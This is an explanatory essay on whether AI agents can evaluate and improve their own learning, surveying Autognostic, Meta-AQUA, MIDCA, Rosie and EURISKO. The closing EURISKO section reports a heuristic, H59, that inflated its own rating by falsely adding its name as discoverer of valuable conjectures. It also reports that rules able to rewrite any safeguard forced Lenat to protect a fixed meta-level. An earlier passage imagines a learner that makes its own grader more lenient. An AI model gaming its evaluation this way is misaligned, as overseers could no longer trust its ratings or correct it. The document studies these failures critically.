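# Reflective Learners and Reflective Problem Solvers: Can an Agent Evaluate and Improve Its Own Learning?

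## Reflecting on reasoning and reflecting on learning

In artificial intelligence, as in psychology, reflection means that an agent examines its own thinking. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal and can learn from what happens, such as a person, a robot, or a program built around a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Psychologists treat reflection as part of metacognition, or "thinking about thinking", a field that goes back to John Flavell's work in the 1970s. Computer scientists adopted the idea because a program that detects its own mistakes needs less supervision, and a program that could improve the way it learns might keep getting better without further help from its designers. Attempts to build the second kind go back to EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, whose rules could rewrite other rules.

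An agent can notice its mistakes without being able to improve the way it learns. Its *learning procedure* is whatever turns experience into lasting changes in its later behaviour. A *reflective problem solver* examines and corrects its own reasoning or its method of solving problems, but does not assess or change its learning procedure. A *reflective learner* also assesses whether its learning procedure improves its performance, and can change the procedure in response.

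Suppose a program repairs calendar software. It solves a task by reading a bug report and writing a patch. Before submitting the patch, it reviews its steps, finds that it read 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, and redoes the work. It has corrected its reasoning, but nothing has carried over to later tasks yet. If it then stores a note to check the date format first, and the note changes how it handles next month's reports, it has learned something. Its learning procedure is to write a note after every mistake and read all the notes before every task.

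The program might also test whether its notes help. It could work through fifty old reports twice, once with the notes and once without, and find that it fixes 36 bugs with them and 41 without, because there are now four hundred notes to read. It could then decide to keep only the notes that have prevented a second mistake. Only at this point is it a reflective learner. A program that measured the harm but could not change its note-taking would meet only half of the definition, as would one that changed its note-taking at random.

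Learning from a failure is easy to confuse with judging one's own learning, since both begin with something going wrong and end with a change. *Meta-TTL* (2026), a method for producing the instructions by which language-model agents improve from one attempt to the next, comes close to the second. The instructions it arrives at include checking, after a failed attempt, whether the acting model ignored its guidance or the guidance was wrong. An agent that follows them questions its guidance as well as its actions. A full reflective learner would also question how it writes guidance.

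### Metareasoning and metalearning

Computer scientists usually draw such systems as two components, X and Y, connected by two arrows. One arrow, monitoring, carries information about Y's state to X, and the other, control, carries instructions from X back to Y. This picture has a precedent in the psychology of memory, where Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished in 1990 between an *object level*, the process being monitored, and a *meta level*, the process that monitors and adjusts it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) illustrates their model with a memory search, in which the object level looks for an item while the meta level estimates how close recall is and decides whether to continue. The meta level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In a computer, X and Y may also be the same component, in which case the program monitors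 itself.

If Y is a process of reasoning, the arrangement is metareasoning. Its standard problem is deciding when to stop. Many algorithms produce better solutions the longer they run, but time is valuable and checking their progress uses some of it, so the meta level has to decide how often to check as well as when to stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a current example, compares two ways of directing long runs by language-model agents, with the same models, workers and budget for each. One controller relies on the accumulated message history, and the other on a compact record that a separate assessment stage maintains. The second did better in every matched setting, and its lead widened as the budget grew. Since both used the same models, the gain came from how the controller directed the work.

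If Y is a learning process, the arrangement is metalearning. When people apply machine learning to a problem, they choose an algorithm, set its parameters, pick the features that seem relevant, look at the results and start again. Metalearning automates one or more of those decisions. In an early form, researchers described many datasets by simple measures, such as the number of examples and classes, and recorded how well various algorithms did on each. They then trained a model to predict from the measures which algorithm would suit a new dataset. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), the object level is the training of a model, and the meta level monitors the training and corrects it within set bounds while it is running.

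A reflective learner must do its own metalearning and check whether it helps. Metalearning alone does not make a learner reflective, because the component that picks the algorithm may be outside the learner, controlled by a researcher, and may keep using the same method without anyone checking that its picks help.

An agent has to evaluate its learning procedure against particular tasks. Every learning algorithm is biased toward some hypotheses before it sees any data, and the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that no bias does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. One learning procedure can therefore be better than another only for certain kinds of problems, and someone has to specify which kinds the agent will face.

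### Two learning rules

Even in the simplest case, an evaluation of learning depends heavily on how we measure the learning. An agent can keep one of two learning rules. With rule A, its test score is 60 plus 2 points per round of practice, and with rule B it is 50 plus 8 points per round. The running totals in the table sum the scores from the first round onwards.

| Rounds | Score under A | Score under B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
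|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| 2 | 64 | 66 | 126 | 124 |
| 3 | 66 | 74 | 192 | 198 |
| 4 | 68 | 82 | 260 | 280 |

After one round A leads by 62 to 58, so an agent that compares current scores keeps A. An agent that compares rates of gain chooses B, which gains 8 points per round to A's 2. After *n* rounds B is ahead if 50 + 8*n* > 60 + 2*n*, or *n* > 5/3, so B leads from the second round on. The agent that kept A did its arithmetic correctly, but it judged a learning rule by its current score, as if it were a finished product.

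Comparing rates can also mislead, because it assumes that the gains will continue. Suppose rule B stops helping after two rounds and leaves the score at 66. Rule A then draws level in the third round and leads by 68 to 66 in the fourth. The choice of rule also depends on what the agent needs the score for. If it sits one examination at the end, only the last score counts. If it has to serve customers while it practises, every round counts, and B's running total is behind A's until the third round. To call B the better rule, we must first decide how many rounds to look at, which scores to count, and how far to trust the trend.

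### The regress of evaluation

If the designer programmed the agent to compare the rules after one round, it will keep A, and it won't discover the mistake however carefully it makes that comparison. If the agent can set the number of rounds itself, it needs a reason to prefer two rounds to one. It could check its earlier choices to see which number had picked out the rules that did well later on, but it would again have to decide how many rounds to count as "later on".

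An *evaluator* is the part of a system, or the person outside it, that judges whether a change was an improvement. If the evaluator can be wrong, it seems to need an evaluator of its own, which in turn needs another. This general problem is the *regress of evaluation*.

The problem is worse when the learning being evaluated also changes the evaluator. Suppose the agent's test is a set of essays marked by a language model, and rule B trains the marker along with the writer. If 6 of the 8 points that B appears to gain each round come from the marker growing more lenient, B's real gain is only 2 points a round, the same as A's. B then always stays 10 points behind A, although the agent's own scores put B ahead from the second round. A *held-out test*, made up of tasks kept away from the agent during improvement and used only to measure the result, would expose the error if something other than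 that marker graded it, but somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) describes the regress for monitoring in general. A monitor that works by inference relies on the capacity it is supposed to check, so it needs a further monitor, and so on without end. The paper concludes that only an alarm that does not reason, and that interrupts the process from outside, can stop the regress. This conclusion is too strong. A spell-checker does not rely on the writer's spelling, and a monitor that reasons differently from the process it checks need not share that process's faults. Such a monitor can have faults of its own, but so can an alarm, which may go off at the wrong moment with no reasoning in the system to detect the error.

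The regress is also easy to overstate because it concerns only how an agent, or anyone else, could know that its evaluator is sound. An evaluator may well be sound without anyone having shown it. Natural selection has produced capable learners with no better test than survival and reproduction. Engineers can therefore stop the series of evaluators where they like. Whatever the agent then cannot change, such as its reward signal, its tests or its rule for keeping changes, is the *fixed part*, and the agent cannot repair errors in it.

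One alternative to stopping the series of evaluations is to apply the evaluator to itself, hoping to find a *fixed point*, here an evaluator that approves itself. Self-approval alone proves little, because an evaluator that approves everything would also approve itself. Another alternative is to let the series go on forever, which the economist Barton Lipman and the researcher Abram Demski have each treated formally.

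### Fixed loops and the agent's own

Liu and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that agents should play a much larger part in judging their own learning. They consider agents meant to keep acquiring new capabilities with little supervision, and find that the way these agents improve is often rigid, transfers poorly between kinds of task, and struggles to keep up as the agents grow more capable. They attribute this to reflection that is mostly *extrinsic*, meaning that people designed the loop in which the agent practises, receives feedback and changes, and the loop itself stays the same. They call for *intrinsic* metacognitive learning, the agent's own ability to evaluate, reflect on and adapt its learning processes.

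They divide this ability into three components. Metacognitive knowledge is the agent's assessment of its capabilities, the tasks and the available learning strategies. Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn and how. Metacognitive evaluation is reflecting on learning experiences to improve future learning. For the agent with two rules, knowledge would include the starting scores of 60 and 50 and the gain from each rule so far, and planning would be the choice between A and B. Evaluation would come some rounds later, when the agent finds that B has levelled off at 66 and becomes more careful about assuming that trends will continue. The regress arises in evaluation, because the agent needs some standard for judging that its earlier choice was poor.

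The calendar program illustrates why a fixed loop might fail in the ways they describe. Its designers could have it practise on old bug reports and keep any change that makes more of the software's automatic tests pass. If they move the program to translating letters, there are no such tests, so the loop has no way to evaluate changes. Even if the program stays with calendars, it will eventually solve every old report, and the loop will then be unable to distinguish good changes from useless ones. A person in that position would look for harder exercises or another way to check the work, but the program cannot, because the choice of exercises is in the part it is not allowed to change.

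This is a good argument against narrow loops, but a weaker one against fixed loops, because a fixed loop can be broad. A rule such as "keep the change if people go on paying for the work" would still apply after the move from calendars to letters. As the lenient marker shows, a fixed loop also has an advantage over an editable one, because the agent cannot change it in its own favour. The paper is also a position paper, so its evidence is an analysis of existing agents and what they lack, not an experiment comparing otherwise equal agents with extrinsic and intrinsic loops.

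Liu and Van Der Schaar contend that many ingredients of intrinsic metacognition already exist, but they do not propose handing everything over to agents. They treat how to divide the work between humans and agents, and how to evaluate an agent's metacognitive learning, as problems to solve. In the example of the two rules, a sensible division would be for people to set the number of rounds and keep the held-out tasks, where the agent's own judgement is least trustworthy, and for the agent to choose and revise its rules.

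Most systems from 2026 fall between the two poles. In *Recursa* (2026), a program called the learner refines the instructions and skills of another, the solver, and stores reflections on its own work to guide later improvements. The learner's experience therefore changes how it improves the solver, but its loop follows a fixed sequence of steps and ends when no edit improves the results or the budget runs out. A few systems, including Hyperagents, make the improvement procedure itself editable.

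### The terms, and four questions

No single work seems to have introduced "reflective learner" and "reflective problem solver" as a pair. The closest to an origin is two papers that Stroulia and Goel published in 1994, *A Model-Based Approach to Reflective Learning* and *Reflective, Self-Adaptive Problem Solvers*. The first describes a problem solver that monitors its reasoning, assigns blame for a failure to some element of its method, and redesigns that element. The two titles do not mark the distinction this report draws. Stroulia and Goel used "reflective learning" to mean learning *by* reflecting on one's problem solving, and this report calls an agent that does this by an unchanging method a reflective problem solver. Teachers use the terms in their own way. *Reflection in Problem Solving and Design*, on a course for engineering students, adopts Donald Schön's ideas about reflective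 practice, with the goal of helping students become independent and creative problem solvers.

*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) makes the same distinction without using these names. It adds a layer of reflection to a textbook design for a learning agent, in which one element acts, another learns and a critic supplies the feedback. It then lists eight loops that the new layer makes possible. In the sixth, the agent reflects on its goals and its progress, and asks "am I stuck?" It may also ask whether a different reward function would serve its higher-level goals better, so it can reflect on part of the evaluator too. In the seventh, it reflects on the mechanism by which it learns, and asks whether it could learn in a different way. The paper sketches an architecture but leaves open how to put the loops into operation.

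Terminology in other work is inconsistent. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 architectures in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* and repeated an older complaint that authors use "introspection" and "reflection" for the same thing and "metareasoning" for different things. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition for language models, where "metacognition" often means only that a model reviews and revises its output. Under the definitions used here, this is correcting one's reasoning, and a system can do it very well without being a reflective learner.

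Labels are therefore a poor guide to what a system does, and it is better to ask the same four questions about each system. What can the agent change: its answers, its method, its learning procedure, or the procedure that changes the learning procedure? What counts as improvement, and over what period? Who or what measures improvement, and could the agent's learning have altered the measurer? What stays fixed?

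The last question is the easiest for a general description to leave unanswered. *RSIFlow* (2026), for example, has a "Meta-Agent" that improves a second agent and also refines itself using feedback from those improvements. That description doesn't specify which parts of itself the Meta-Agent changes. It changes only its harness, the software through which its language model operates. The parameters of that model, which does the diagnosing and the choosing, stay the same.

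## Autognostic and Meta-AQUA: programs that diagnose their own failures

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built programs that explained their own mistakes and learned from the explanations. Both programs had to work out which step in a long chain of reasoning caused a bad result, a problem called *blame assignment*. A wrong answer does not show which step was faulty, and a program that changes a sound step may make itself worse.

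### A route planner that redesigns itself

*Learning Problem-Solving Concepts by Reflecting on Problem Solving* (Stroulia and Goel, 1994) describes Autognostic, a program that monitors and repairs a route planner called Router. Router's map divides a town into neighbourhoods. The large ones list the major streets, and the smaller ones inside them add the minor streets. To plan a route, Router finds the neighbourhoods of the start and the goal, looks in its memory for a similar route, and then searches. If the start and the goal share a neighbourhood, it can extend a path from the start one intersection at a time until it reaches the goal.

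Autognostic has a model of this procedure, called a task structure. For each task, the model records what information goes in and comes out, which methods can do the task, which subtasks each method needs, and some conditions that a correct result must meet. For example, a planned route must begin at the start and end at the goal, and the neighbourhood Router chooses for the starting point must contain that point. These conditions only partly describe a good result, so a result can meet all of them and still be poor.

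In one example, Router has to find a route from the corner of 10th and Center to the corner of Dalney and Ferst. It picks a large neighbourhood, z1, that contains both, and returns a route along 10th to Atlantic, down Atlantic to Ferst, and along Ferst to Dalney. The route works, but feedback from outside the program supplies a shorter one, along 10th to Dalney and then down Dalney to Ferst.

Autognostic works down through its record of every subtask and its result. It first checks whether route planning as a whole could have produced the shorter route. That route has the right start and end, so the fault must be in a subtask. Autognostic then checks the step that extends the path, which requires every intersection to be in the chosen neighbourhood. The shorter route breaks this condition because at least one of its intersections is missing from z1. Autognostic looks up which neighbourhood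 contains them all and finds a smaller one, za. It then has to explain why Router chose z1 instead of za. The only condition on that choice is that the neighbourhood must contain the start, and both do, so Router had no rule for preferring one to the other.

Autognostic can repair this by deleting the link between the start and z1 or by adding a step that chooses between neighbourhoods. In the example, it adds the step. It searches its model for a relation that distinguishes the two neighbourhoods, finds that z1 covers za, and has Router select the most specific neighbourhood from then on. A human programmer still has to rewrite the function that finds neighbourhoods to return a list instead of a single neighbourhood. Router then tries the same problem again and finds the shorter route.

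Autognostic can also correct errors in the model. If a subtask violates one of its conditions but the final route is acceptable, Autognostic can revise the condition instead of the subtask. Outside feedback therefore overrides the program's own standards, and the program cannot check whether that feedback is right.

This is a clear case of a reflective problem solver, and a fairly powerful one, since it changes its method as well as its answer. However, its test of the change is weak. Stroulia and Goel count success on the failed problem as strong evidence that the change was appropriate, but that problem tests only one route. A start and a goal in the same large neighbourhood may be in different small ones, and Router would then have to search differently, perhaps with worse results.

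Autognostic also never examines whether its way of redesigning Router works. Suppose that over a hundred failures it added a selection step fifty times and deleted a link fifty times, and that 40 of the added steps lasted but only 10 of the deletions did. An agent that assessed its own learning would come to prefer adding steps, but Autognostic has no procedure for making that comparison. Its designers recognised part of the problem, writing that the program might try to find out why a repair failed but would need a model of its own reflection to do so. They suggested that the language they used to model Router could also describe reflection, since reflection is a reasoning task like any other. Somebody would still have to supply that model with conditions for a good repair.

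Later work used a self-model to direct learning as well as repair. In *Using Model-Based Reflection to Guide Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has to defend a city in a computer war game. The agent uses its self-model to find the part of the task where it should learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards). Meta-AQUA, the other program from Georgia Tech, had to work out both where and how it should learn.

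### Choosing what to learn, and in what order

Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and tries to explain why things happen in them. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, gave it a library of learning algorithms, so after a failure it has to decide which ones to use and in what order. The order matters because one algorithm can undo the work of another. For example, one algorithm might delete every memory with a confidence of 3 or less, while another adds 1 to the confidence of memories that have proved useful. A useful memory with a confidence of 3 then survives only if the program strengthens it before running the deletion.

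When a story contradicts one of its explanations, Meta-AQUA searches a library of typical failures for one that matches the record of its reasoning. Each entry comes with *learning goals*, which are changes to the program's knowledge that should prevent the failure from happening again. A planner then arranges the learning algorithms into a sequence that achieves these goals. This way of assigning blame works only if someone has anticipated the kind of failure, whereas Autognostic's requires a description of how each step should work.

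In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA starts with the information that dogs bark only at living things and bark when something threatens them. It concludes that the vase threatened the dog. A few sentences later, an officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests a character named Elvis, and the story explains that the dog barked because it detected the drug. Meta-AQUA finds three faults in its reasoning and sets a goal for each.

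| Fault | Learning goal | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| It had the wrong definition of barking | Reconcile the definition with the vase | Broadens the definition to include lifeless objects |
| It had no explanation that involved detecting drugs | Acquire the new explanation | Generalises it to other dogs and containers, and stores it |
| It retrieved the threat explanation in the wrong situation | Differentiate the two explanations | Files each under the situations in which it applies |

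Meta-AQUA files its explanations by the kind of object the dog barks at, so it must broaden the definition of barking before it files anything, or the filing will rely on the old definition. It must also store the new explanation before separating it from the old one. The planner derives this order from descriptions of what each algorithm requires and changes, just as it would work out that a tower of blocks must be built from the bottom up. When a dog barks at a refrigerator in a later story, Meta-AQUA predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

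Meta-AQUA can also change a learning goal partway through. In another story the dog barks at a rug, and the program retrieves neither explanation, because a rug is neither alive nor a container. Its initial goal is to acquire a new explanation, but when it stores one, it detects a similar explanation already in memory. It then replaces the goal of acquiring knowledge with the goal of reorganising it, and merges the two explanations into a rule that dogs may bark at places where people hide things.

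### Planned learning, random learning and none

Diagnosis and planning take time, so Cox and Ram tested whether they helped. They generated six random sequences of stories, 166 stories in all, and ran Meta-AQUA on each sequence once under each of three conditions. With planned learning, it worked as described above. With random learning, it still diagnosed its failures, but it skipped the learning goals, matched algorithms directly to faults and ran them in random order. In the third condition, it read the stories without learning.

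The program kept what it had learned from story to story within a run, but started each run afresh. For every odd or interesting event, it could earn up to three points: one for posing a question, one for giving any answer, and one for giving an answer that the researcher judged correct. The runs differ in length because each continued until the computer ran out of memory.

| Run | Stories | Planned learning | Random learning | No learning |
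|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 106 | 98 | 43 |
| 3 | 28 | 120 | 102 | 60 |
| 4 | 24 | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 57 | 49 | 27 |
| 6 | 28 | 103 | 66 | 54 |
| Average | 27.7 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |

Planned learning scored highest in every run. The gap is much wider if we count only correct answers, at least in the fourth run, where Meta-AQUA gave 25 correct answers with planned learning, 7 with random learning and 1 with none. With planned learning, it also made fewer attempts to learn, 8 compared with 26 for random learning, because it had fewer failures left to learn from.

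Cox and Ram conclude that learning in an arbitrary order can be worse than not learning at all, but their evidence is thin. Learning in random order scored higher overall than no learning in all six runs. In the fourth, the only run they report story by story, it scored lower on just one story, 6 points to 7. Both versions of the program posed four questions on that story and answered none correctly. The version without learning scored higher because it gave three wrong answers instead of two, and any answer earns a point.

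The results better support a weaker claim, that learning can help and still be much worse than it could be. Random learning raised the average score by 63%, so a program that checked only whether it was improving would have had no reason to abandon it. The program would have had to compare different ways of learning to discover that it could do much better.

It is also unclear why planned learning did better. The random version lacked both learning goals and a sensible order, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A version without goals that always changed definitions before filing anything under them might have done nearly as well. The advantage also varied, from 4 points in the first run to 37 in the sixth.

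### How far Meta-AQUA is a reflective learner

Meta-AQUA comes closer than Autognostic to being a reflective learner, because it builds a different learning plan for each failure. But it always uses the same rules to build the plan. Its library links each type of failure to certain learning goals, its algorithm descriptions link those goals to methods, and neither link changes when a plan turns out badly. The program also looks for faults only in its knowledge and in how it retrieves that knowledge. Cox and Ram listed other causes, including poor goals and flawed reasoning strategies, but did not implement them.

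The last step in their outline of the program is to evaluate the learning, which they marked "not implemented". They suggested that the program could check a new piece of knowledge the next time it used it, or deliberately try to prove it false. Either check would help it catch a bad lesson. To find out whether it was choosing its lessons badly, it would also need to track which goals and algorithms the bad ones came from. It would then need to stop relying on those goals and algorithms.

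Meta-AQUA is therefore a reflective problem solver with an unusually flexible learning procedure. Its designers did the reflective learning themselves when they compared three ways of responding to failure over 166 stories and found the best one. A program that ran this comparison on itself and adopted the winner would be a reflective learner. The designers also left people to decide when self-diagnosis is worth the time and suggested, as a rule of thumb, using it only where learning algorithms can interfere with one another. The only other program they knew of that reasoned about which learning method to use was J. Cheng's ISM, from 1995. ISM adjusted its learning as it ran, but it picked a single algorithm each time, so it did not have to decide the order in which to run several.

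Meta-AQUA would have had difficulty assessing itself in any case. Cox, Oates and Perlis point out in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (2011) that it has no model of what its knowledge contains. It cannot report which kinds of task it is good at, so it could hardly detect that its abilities were improving too slowly. It also has no measure of confidence to tell whether it is getting close to an answer.

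A successor called MIDCA did not fill the gap. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) tested it as a gardener that has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones, but does not know that its herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies and MIDCA cannot explain why, it treats the missing explanation as a failure of its own reasoning. It retrieves a pattern that attributes the failure to an incomplete description of spraying, and sets a goal to learn a better description. In two experiments of 2,000 random trials each, MIDCA achieved more of its goals than a standard planner that could neither learn nor reject harmful goals.

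MIDCA had only one learning algorithm in these tests, and the plan in the gardening example had a single step, so it did not have to choose between algorithms or order steps. Its advantage over a planner that cannot learn does not show that self-diagnosis helped, because a program that simply updated its description of spraying after every surprise might have done as well. Cox and colleagues consider a comparison with that kind of learner problematic because they already count deliberate learning as metacognition.

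### Automatic and deliberate learning

Autognostic and Meta-AQUA left their learning procedures unexamined largely because that work remained to be done. *Learning Fast and Slow* (Laird and Mohan, 2018) proposes keeping part of learning fixed by design. Level 1 consists of built-in mechanisms that run all the time, such as a rule that adjusts the value of an action after each reward. The agent cannot start or stop them. Level 2 consists of strategies that the agent chooses, such as repeating a phone number or testing itself with flash cards. These strategies have no learning mechanism of their own, but they produce experiences that Level 1 learns from. The agent therefore has less control over its learning than Meta-AQUA, which decides when to run its learning algorithms.

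An agent can also learn new Level 2 strategies, for instance by noticing that it remembers numbers better after repeating them. It could therefore be a reflective learner without involving Level 1. For example, it could compare flash cards with rereading, find that flash cards work better, and change how it studies.

Rosie, the robot Laird and Mohan use as their example, makes little use of this freedom. It has learned more than thirty puzzles and games from human instructors. When it does not know what a task requires, it always asks the instructor, and when it has succeeded with instruction, it always replays the episode and analyses why the steps worked. It does not consider whether another strategy would be better. Rosie learns new tasks faster when they overlap with old ones because it has more knowledge to build on. Its learning procedure has not changed, so an agent that learns faster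 has not necessarily become better at learning.

The main argument for preventing an agent from changing its Level 1 is that the agent must act and learn at the same time. It should learn what it can from every experience, even when it is busy. Deliberate strategies cannot guarantee this, because they compete with other tasks and the agent drops them when something urgent comes up, while automatic mechanisms keep working. A small shared set of automatic mechanisms might also replace the separate ones that researchers have built for learning by analogy, instruction and demonstration. Laird and Mohan claim only that such a set may be enough, and they do not argue at length that an agent should be unable to change it. A stronger reason for this restriction is that an agent that damaged its Level 1 might lose the ability to learn that it had done so.

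They do allow for a Level 3, which consists of attempts to modify Level 1. People do this when they sleep more, exercise or take stimulants. Their only example of an artificial agent doing it is a character in the television series *Westworld* who raises her own intelligence, although EURISKO's rules could rewrite one another decades earlier.

An agent with a fixed Level 1 can only work around that level's faults. If it forgets whatever it has seen only once, it can make a habit of looking twice, but it will always need the second look. It also cannot refuse to learn from an experience it knows is misleading. Other faults are harder to detect, because the agent relies on Level 1 when it judges its strategies. Suppose it remembers successes better than failures. It studies ten topics with flash cards and passes six of the ten tests, but later it remembers all six passes and only one of the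 four failures. It will then conclude that flash cards worked six times out of seven. Written records would correct the error, but the agent would first need a reason to distrust its memory.

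## EURISKO: a program whose rules rated and rewrote each other

EURISKO is about a decade older than the two Georgia Tech programs, but unlike them, it could form rules about how to change its own rules, and it kept or dropped them according to how they performed. Douglas Lenat built it because his earlier program, AM (1976), had stopped making progress. AM started with elementary set theory and 243 heuristics (rules of thumb) for proposing new concepts and judging which were interesting. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but it could not find new heuristics for the new areas it reached, so its discoveries tapered off. Lenat thought he could simply add heuristics to the subjects AM explored. He reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he expected and that the first successes took about six years.

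### Rules stored as concepts

EURISKO stores each concept as a *unit*, a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for instance, lists the kinds of weapon the gun counts as, the damage it does, and who entered the unit and when. The unit also has two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The first rates the gun as a weapon. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the gun. The second rates the unit as a piece of EURISKO's knowledge. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from it.

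A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for the conditions under which it applies, the actions it takes, its performance so far and its worth. Heuristics examine, alter and create units, so they can do the same to one another, and EURISKO has no separate kind of rule for changing rules. Lenat also represented the program's main loop as units so that EURISKO could rewrite how it chose and carried out its work, but its changes to that loop always produced bugs.

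The loop starts with a topic, such as games. Each topic has an *agenda*, a list of tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for doing it. EURISKO rechecks the reasons for the top task, and if its rating drops below that of the next task, it puts the task back and tries again. It then collects the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to more general concepts above it, and runs the ones that apply until they finish or time runs out. Other things being equal, it prefers heuristics with a higher worth. Afterwards it records how many succeeded and how much time and memory they used, and decides whether to put the task back on the agenda.

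In one case, EURISKO tried to improve a heuristic named H12, which it had used successfully many times. Another heuristic recommends generalising anything with such a record. When the resulting task reached the top of the agenda, a third heuristic changed an AND to an OR in H12's quick test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed the quick test more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and the test was no faster. For example, if the old test let through 10 of every 100 concepts and H12 was useful on 6 of them, a new test that let through 50 would give the program 40 more concepts to examine, but the heuristic would still be useful on only 6.

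EURISKO deleted the new version. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions and one against ever generalising a quick test. Most such rules would be wrong or too extreme, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the rule about quick tests.

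Unlike Autognostic, EURISKO used the result of one change to its rules to guide later changes. To that extent it was a reflective learner, although its evidence was one failed change and whatever records it collected afterwards.

### Fleets for a space war game

EURISKO's best-known result came from a tournament of the war game *Traveller*. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters, most of them with around ten possible values, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so nobody could try every design. Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

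EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old design and the new one, and looked for differences that could explain the result. It turned each difference into a possible design rule, checked the rules against earlier battles, and ran new battles to decide among those that remained. The surviving rules then guided the next alterations. One of the more general rules was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it, so the final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Most of them were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

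The fleet won the 1981 tournament. Most opponents had about 20 large ships, and in the typical battle they destroyed more ships than they lost, but ran out first. EURISKO's fleet had 81 ships left to its opponent's 15 after one exchange of fire, 70 to 11 after two, and 46 to 1 after four. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The organisers changed the rules, and a new design won in 1982. According to a later summary by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, the organisers told Lenat that they would cancel the contest if he entered again.

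Much of the fleet's strength came from loopholes. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat had no objection, because he wanted to win the tournament, not learn about naval warfare.

The victories are good evidence that the fleets were strong, since neither EURISKO nor Lenat chose the opponents, but weaker evidence that EURISKO had learned to learn. A similar though less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so at least one other entrant had found much the same strategy. Lenat also inspected the program's work about every twelve hours of computing, or about a hundred times over the 1,300 hours he reports. He removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those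 he "understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

These percentages are Lenat's impression, as he did not measure them. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. If so, the ratings that decided which heuristics survived were partly his. He could have tested how much EURISKO's own judgement added by giving the same daily attention to a version that altered fleets at random and never revised its heuristics.

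Lenat came closest to such a comparison in another domain, a simulation of evolving animals. EURISKO identified which changes often occurred together in successful offspring and made those combinations more likely. One animal, for example, acquired thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears in one generation. Lenat reports that the animals improved rapidly when heuristics guided the mutations, but hardly at all when the mutations were random. The 1983 paper gives no figures, but this result supports the claim that learned rules about what to change can speed up improvement.

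EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. In about 500 hours of mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. When applied to programming, it occasionally improved its own code but made many more changes that were useless or harmful. It did better with three-dimensional microchips, for which Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported some novel designs and design rules in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*.

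### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 had become highly rated without discovering anything. To rate its heuristics, EURISKO recorded in each conjecture's unit which of them had contributed to its discovery. Heuristics worked by editing units, so they could edit these records too. H59 edited the list of discoverers, and EURISKO raised its worth as if the list were accurate. This could happen without anyone designing the trick or the program intending to cheat, because EURISKO was producing many heuristics and favouring those with high ratings. A heuristic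 that raised its own rating by any means was therefore likely to last.

Lenat does not give the formula for worth, but a simple one illustrates the effect. Suppose that a heuristic gains 10 points for every valuable conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. In a run with 60 such conjectures, one heuristic finds 35, another finds 25 and H59 finds none, so they should gain 350, 250 and 0 points. If H59 adds its name to all 60, it gains 600 points, more than either of the others. Its rating now measures how often it is listed, which has nothing to do with its usefulness. EURISKO will run it more often and may try to produce variants of it, since a long record of success is a reason to generalise a heuristic.

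The conjectures themselves kept their proper ratings, and H59 depended on those ratings because it signed only conjectures that already had a high worth. EURISKO could therefore still identify a good result while crediting the wrong rule for it. This is a serious fault in a reflective learner, which has to know which parts of its learning procedure work before it can improve the procedure. One way to find out without using the lists would be to switch H59 off and repeat the run. The program would make the same 60 valuable conjectures, which would show that H59 was useless, but it would have to do every run twice to check a single heuristic.

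Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a fixed part in the strict sense, and it limited a program that Lenat had designed to be open to change throughout.

He does not describe what the protected code did, but protecting only the calculation of worth would not have been enough. If heuristics could still edit the list of discoverers, the unchanged formula would have kept rewarding H59 for a false record. The protected code would also have had to record which heuristic actually produced the conjecture and block all other changes to the list.

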